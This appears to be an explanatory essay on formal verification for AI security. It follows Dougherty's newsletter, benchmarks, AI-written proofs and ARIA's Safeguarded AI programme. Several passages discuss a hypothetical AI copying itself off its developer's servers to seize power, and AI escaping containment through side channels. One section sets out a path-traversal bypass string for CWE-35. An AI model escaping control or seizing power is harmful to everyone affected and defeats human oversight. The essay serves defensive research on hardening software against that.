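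Omohundro largely agrees with Gross and Agrawal. He has conceded that bounding the behaviour of transformers may not be fruitful, and would have the AI write a simpler program together with a proof. Tegmark's proposal in *Provably Safe AI* to extract the learned algorithm also avoids the noise, by discarding the network. For this task, the extracted program would be a one-line function that returns the maximum, which is easy to prove correct. Gross and Agrawal later launched Theorem, a company that treats AI as an untrusted source of code and looks for scalable ways to check that code.

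### Singh's case for certifying models

In a June keynote, *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (Singh, 2026), Gagandeep Singh, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, challenged the common view that formal methods are "too rigid, complex, or unscalable" for the most advanced models. Singh was scheduled to make the same case a month earlier at the guaranteed safe AI seminar. The seminar announcement, *GSAI Seminar May 2026* (Lummis, 2026), called for substantial investment in such methods.

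The best evidence for this is *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a program from Singh's group that calculates bounds on the probability that a language model's response to a given prompt passes some test. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so its possible responses form an enormous tree. BEAVER repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished branch and extends it by one token. When it reaches the end of a response, it runs the test. Suppose the responses found so far that pass account for 60% of the total probability, those that fail account for 15%, and the other 25% is unresolved. Then the true probability of passing must be between 60% and 85%, and further work can only narrow the range.

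Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, testing for leaked private information, insecure code and toxic language. BEAVER certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a method based on random sampling with the same budget. They also sampled adversarial instructions placed around the same request. For every model and task, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of these contexts were risky.

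BEAVER is a counterexample to the "nonstarter" claim. It works on models millions of times larger than those of Gross and colleagues, and its bounds hold with certainty. But it can prove danger much more easily than safety. If a prompt counts as safe when at least 99% of the probability passes the test, BEAVER can certify it as risky by finding bad responses with a total probability of just over 1%. Certifying it as safe requires finding good responses that total 99%, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length.

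The deterministic guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time, and any claim about prompts in general depends on sampling them. The guarantee is only as good as the test for harmfulness, and Wadhwa and colleagues use tests from existing benchmarks because, they acknowledge, harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Such certificates would help a developer decide whether to release a model, but they do not give the guarantee over all inputs that Gross and colleagues wanted. Dougherty could accept every result in the paper and still think that proofs should be about code.

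### Proofs about code

Proofs about code looked hard as recently as mid-2025. VERINA, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, tests models on writing code, specifications and proofs. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and good specifications for 51.0%, but completed only 3.6% of the proofs with one attempt at each.

Later that year Bursuc and colleagues, including Dougherty, published a benchmark of 12,504 specifications for which a model must write both the program and the proof. Ready-made language models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 82% in Dafny. These figures aren't a fair comparison of the languages, because Dafny relies on an automatic solver for much of the work and the three sets contain different tasks. The change over time on an older test of proofs about Dafny programs is more informative,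 since the success rate there had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

By 2026 researchers had moved from single functions to larger software. VeriSoftBench, which Dougherty covered early that year, takes 500 proof tasks from 23 real projects, including compilers and smart contracts. Dougherty liked it because earlier Lean tests had depended too much on the quirks of Lean's mathematics library. The agent in *Vero* that chose the slow search also worked at this larger scale. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* proposes better measures of the quality of AI-written proofs, in the hope that people can eventually stop racing to patch one vulnerability after another.

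AI progressed even faster at mathematics. In September 2024 Dougherty relayed the mathematician Terence Tao's assessment that OpenAI's newest model had improved from the level of an incompetent graduate student to that of a mediocre one. Dougherty guessed that one mathematics student is equivalent to one software developer good enough for guaranteed safe AI. If that guess is roughly right, there is no longer a shortage of such developers.

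### Riemann.v

In 2023 Dougherty imagined an alien sending a one-gigabyte file containing a proof, written for the proof assistant Coq, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Dougherty advised readers not to feel obliged to believe the hypothesis just because Coq accepted the proof. They argued that an unread proof is evidence like any other, and that a gigabyte is too much to read. They also advised against asking an LLM to summarize the proof.

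When a reader asked what could go wrong, Dougherty mentioned bugs in Coq and mistakes in translating mathematics into code, but said their main concern was understanding. A friend had suggested splitting a million-line proof among 1,000 experts, with 1,000 lines each. Dougherty guessed this would give two or three times as much assurance as trusting the software alone.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude, that was very like the alien's file (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, or about a gigabyte at 60 characters a line. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A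 version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein reported that computer checks had confirmed it too (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The friend's scheme would have needed 17,000 experts for the first version and 76 for the second.

Dougherty's advice now looks too cautious, at least for mathematics. Independent checks make a bug in any one piece of software much less worrying. The statement being proved is short enough for experts to read in full, and they have agreed on its meaning for well over a century, so they can check that the file proves the right thing. Mathematicians still have good reason to study the proof, but they can believe the result before they finish.

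Dougherty did not make the comparison with AI safety; Dougherty's newsletter editions up to July 2026 predate the proof. A specification of safe behaviour is long, and there is no agreed version. If a company released an equally well-checked proof that its AI met a 7,000-page specification, everyone could skip reading the proof, but somebody would still have to read the specification and decide whether an AI that met it would be safe.

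## What does Dougherty think the agenda is good for?

Dougherty wants to apply easily produced proofs to the ordinary software that everything else depends on. Dougherty recalls a researcher who works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control telling them at a conference that "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot". SSH is the program administrators use to log in to distant computers. The researcher wanted Dougherty to make sure it wasn't broken, and Dougherty said they would see what they could do.

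### Making a takeover slower

Dougherty's argument, set out in October 2025, starts with the time it takes to verify software. In Project Everest, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere spent years on verified versions of the software behind HTTPS, the protocol that protects web traffic. Dougherty expects that with AI writing the proofs, people could do the same for other critical software in much less time. This is a forecast, and Dougherty gave no figures for either side of the comparison.

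Good evidence already existed that such software resists attack. In HACMS, a programme run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, hired attackers tried to break into real machines, including a crewed helicopter, that ran on formally verified components. The components withstood the attacks. Ammann cites this result in the 2026 plan for Safeguarded AI, but she adds that the effort of writing proofs has historically scaled badly with the size of the system.

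Dougherty then argues that AI changes how much security is worth buying. Everybody benefits from a secure power grid, but its owners normally pay only for protection against the attackers they expect. If an AI system might copy itself out of its developer's servers and try to seize power, it could make sense to harden the grid to a degree that would be absurd against human criminals. Dougherty claims only that this would slow a takeover. In a 2026 post they compared the morality of AI security work to that of the activists who handed out clean needles in Philadelphia during the AIDS epidemic. The needles made drug use less deadly without ending it, and hardened software would similarly limit what a dangerous AI could do without making the AI itself safer.

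Once a proof has closed the spec-implementation gap, an attacker can exploit only side channels and mistakes in the specification. How reassuring that is depends on how many of these remain. In *Patching ~All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software?*, Niplav (2025), who writes under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that vulnerabilities are already moving from pure software into the underlying hardware. Niplav's examples include Spectre, which exploits the way processors predict their next operations, and Rowhammer, which corrupts memory by repeatedly reading neighboring cells. Software fixes for such flaws, where they exist, can slow the machine considerably.

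An attacker can also go around a verified component. Suppose a system has 100 components, each with an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker in. The chance of at least one way in is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Proving 50 of the components secure reduces it only to 39%, while proving 90 reduces it to 10%. So a few ambitious verification projects achieve little unless they cover the components that matter most. Dougherty is keen on automated security audits partly because they would show where to focus limited verification effort.

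Dougherty is also interested in using verified software to contain AI systems, though they think a sufficiently capable system could probably still escape through a side channel.

### Proving that a file path is safe

*Proof-Carrying Code Completions*, a paper Dougherty covered in mid-2025, shows how this could work on a small scale. It deals with programs that open files at a user's request.

A website might let visitors fetch pictures from one folder. In a file path, "../" means "go up one folder", so a visitor who asks for "../passwords" might receive a file from outside that folder. A programmer might try to prevent this by deleting every "../" from the request. But if a visitor types ".../...//", a filter that makes a single pass deletes two copies of "../", and the three leftover characters form a new one. A tester could easily miss this weakness, which is common enough to have its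 own number, CWE-35, in a public catalogue of software flaws.

The paper applies Necula's proof-carrying code to a language model, which writes both the code and a proof that the user's computer checks. The user doesn't have to write a specification, because a tool finds every call to a dangerous function, such as the one that opens a file, and attaches a condition that must hold before the call. The model has to prove that the condition always holds. It could not prove this for the faulty filter, but it could for a program that opens a file only after checking that the path doesn't contain two dots.

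The researchers built a prototype in Dafny. On the first attempt, it produced code that provably avoids CWE-35, an assurance that Python code from GPT-4 lacked. The prototype used 3,350 tokens, which would cost about a fifth of a cent at the price Niplav quotes for a cheap model's output, 60 cents per million tokens.

This is a single case study of one kind of flaw, but it avoids much of the elicitation problem, as Rust's ban on memory errors does. It still leaves the world-spec gap. If the picture folder contains a shortcut to another folder, a path with no dots can still lead outside the picture folder, and a condition that mentions only dots would allow it.

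### Who pays, and who checks the patches?

Niplav estimated what it would cost to have AI find and fix most of the vulnerabilities in open-source software, the freely shared code that much of the internet runs on. The median estimate was about $1.9 billion, with a 90% interval from $31 million to $168 billion. The mean was much higher, at about $140 billion, because a few very expensive scenarios account for most of it.

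The ends of the interval differ by a factor of more than 5,000, so it is little help in predicting the actual cost. Niplav also thought the estimate was too low, since it left out human supervisors, testing infrastructure and flaws that arise only when several programs interact. Even the median is large for the field. The European Union's main programme for such software spent about €340 million between 2018 and 2025. Niplav therefore asked anyone who expects language models to protect against an AI takeover by fixing the world's infrastructure to say who will pay.

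In *March April 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Dougherty admitted to being "almost centrally the guy" Niplav had in mind. Dougherty thought people could reduce most of the other costs but treated the cost of tokens as a minimum. That minimum falls as models get cheaper, but Niplav had already explained why waiting is dangerous. Once AI can find vulnerabilities automatically, attackers can use it too, so defenders might have less than a year.

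Niplav also worried about the volunteers and engineers who maintain open-source projects. They review changes at human speed, and would have to be especially careful if attackers were submitting subtly harmful AI-written code at the same time. Dougherty agreed that many maintainers don't want AI-written code at all, and proposed proving the patches correct. The maintainers would help write the specification, and could then ignore how the AI arrived at the patch.

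This would help with the fear of hidden flaws. But a maintainer who accepts a patch has to look after it for years, and may reasonably want to understand it even if it is correct. Writing a specification also takes time that maintainers don't have.

Dougherty had doubts about whether the project was worth the money. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 suggested that bad software can cost billions, but they conceded that a public project might not have prevented it. They also thought open-source software was already fairly secure. The widely used download tool curl had 23 catalogued vulnerabilities in 2023 and 18 in 2024, which Dougherty did not consider catastrophic. They quoted the computer scientist Tony Hoare's admission that the world "does not suffer significantly" from the problem his research was meant to solve.

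A year later this looked much too relaxed. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, and combined them to turn ordinary user access into complete control of a machine. It had also found a flaw in code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Dougherty called Niplav's post "wildly prescient" about this effort, Project Glasswing. By early 2026 Dougherty thought attackers had the advantage and people needed to harden software quickly. They wished for something like the preparations for the year 2000 bug, on which the world spent $300–600 billion, according to a figure they took from a chatbot. Niplav's median estimate is less than 1% of that.

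Niplav was right about the maintainers too. Anthropic found in May 2026 that maintainers had become a major bottleneck, even though it sent them detailed reports, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. The security firm Trail of Bits responded by having its own experts sort the real findings from the false ones and work on fixes with the maintainers, as it describes in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). It covered 19 projects in the first week.

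Proofs should take more work than finding and patching flaws. In a reply to Dougherty, Niplav recalled that the proofs for some verified systems were more than ten times as long as the source code. The best evidence that AI can now write such long proofs comes from October 2026. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that Anthropic and Theorem, Gross and Agrawal's company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, far more than any team could have written by hand.

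This strongly supports Dougherty's forecast about cost. The proofs also cover the compiled code, which is what the machine runs, so a faulty compiler can't undermine them. If the existing code passes, no maintainer has to accept a new version. But proving a security property establishes much less than full correctness, and a library that fails still needs a patch and someone to approve it.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists two obstacles besides cost: missing tools and the risk that nobody adopts the verified code. COBOL, for example, an old language that banks and governments still use, exists in many incompatible versions, so it is hard to state precisely what a COBOL program means. Cheaper proofs don't remove that difficulty, though AI might also help build the missing tools.

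### A new name and a new programme

When Dougherty renamed the newsletter at the end of 2025, they gave three reasons. First, they considered guaranteed safe AI "very scifi" and saw more to gain from work that was fairly easy and uncontroversial but that nobody would do by default. Second, the word "guarantee" did not suggest the Swiss cheese model of safety, which layers several imperfect defenses. Third, they wanted to write directly about what formal methods could do for AI security, which the old name made harder.

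Safeguarded AI was moving in a similar direction. ARIA, the British government agency that runs the £59 million programme, had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit to adapt leading AI models to work with the programme's new mathematical tools. Dougherty had heard people call this a new frontier lab. That would normally have worried Dougherty, but they felt fairly good about this one because its purpose was narrow.

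ARIA cancelled the grant in autumn 2025, explaining that AI was advancing so fast that general-purpose models would acquire the necessary skills anyway, "without requiring a dedicated R&D organisation". Dougherty thought this was roughly true, but was surprised that Dalrymple's team had not expected it when drawing up the original plan. Dougherty wondered whether the team had instead been put off by the difficulty of giving a new organisation that much money and keeping its incentives right, but admitted that this was speculation and that the team should have foreseen that problem too.

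ARIA's forecast has held up well so far. The models that now write millions of lines of proof are general-purpose, although they work in established languages, not the one ARIA is developing.

The programme also dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann took over as director and Dalrymple became an adviser. ARIA explains in *Safeguarded AI* that it had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI while the riskiest models were still unavailable to the public, but that progress had been too fast. In her May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that governments had become less likely to agree in time to require powerful AI to act only through verified gatekeepers. She moved the £18 million into tools and made society's resilience the more immediate goal.

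Dougherty, who had long been rooting for this "controversial scifi", welcomed her appointment and expected her to apply formal methods aggressively to AI security. They later advertised a job helping her run a £20 million funding call for AI, formal methods and cybersecurity. ARIA published the call on 20 May and has since funded eight projects, including one to protect code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect announced a later round in which teams of defenders could apply for £2.5–3.5 million each.

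Ammann chose cybersecurity first because it is urgent and because AI could quickly extend what formal methods can do there. She still plans to move on to energy grids, medical devices and other physical systems, so her choice doesn't mean she has adopted Dougherty's view of what is feasible. But the two now agree about where people should focus. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and their assumptions. She is looking for tools that help people work out and examine what they want, which Dougherty had asked somebody to fund.

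### Will the proofs reach AI security?

In autumn 2025 Dougherty warned that investment in AI for mathematics would not automatically make AI more secure. Dougherty expected most of the companies to move from mathematics to software in 2026, but software companies work on what their customers want. Early in 2026 Dougherty gave up trying to cover all the new work on generating verified programs because there was so much of it. They told readers to assume that none of it would reach AI security unless somebody made it happen, and invited them to prove this wrong. Dougherty aims to persuade formal-methods researchers to treat AI security as an important customer, and to teach AI security people what to ask for.

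Others are starting to take up some of these ideas. In 2026 RAND, an American research institute, examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on, a question summarised in Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). Another RAND study, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, proposes a design for protecting trained models from the most capable state attackers. It reserves formal methods for the parts that need the highest assurance, and combines them with strict separation between systems and devices that let data flow in only one direction. Dougherty would recognise this as the Swiss cheese approach, which layers several imperfect defences. The drawbacks are that such a data centre would have limited connections to the outside and could not easily change its software.

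RAND also paid for a practical test, described in Galois' *High Voltage*. Galois and the company Math, Inc. set out to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux code that set up connections for WireGuard, a program for private networking. They aimed to prove that the code follows the protocol and makes no memory errors, and to do so faster than people could by hand. The code is small, but it is already in use and wasn't written with proofs in mind, so it tests Dougherty's plan better than a purpose-built example would.

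Proofs also compete with easier methods. Dougherty likes to say that testing a program's stated properties on many generated inputs gives 80% of the value of a proof for 20% of the effort. A related technique, fuzzing, runs a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it misbehave. Dougherty's organisation, Forall R&D, was funded to find out whether AI could make fuzzers much more powerful by improving their test set-ups as they run. Posting as Quinn, Dougherty reported a negative result and said they no longer expected much from the idea, but still had to write it up. Without the details, it is hard to tell whether the idea failed or only this version of it.

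Other kinds of AI bug-hunting do work. Dougherty noted in early 2026 that the company AISLE had found 12 previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, apparently without any formal methods. A year earlier, Dougherty had been telling people about their own plan to find bugs in projects like OpenSSL, patch them and prove the patches correct. Dougherty dropped the plan because they disliked the proof language it relied on, and has since wondered whether they should have kept going.
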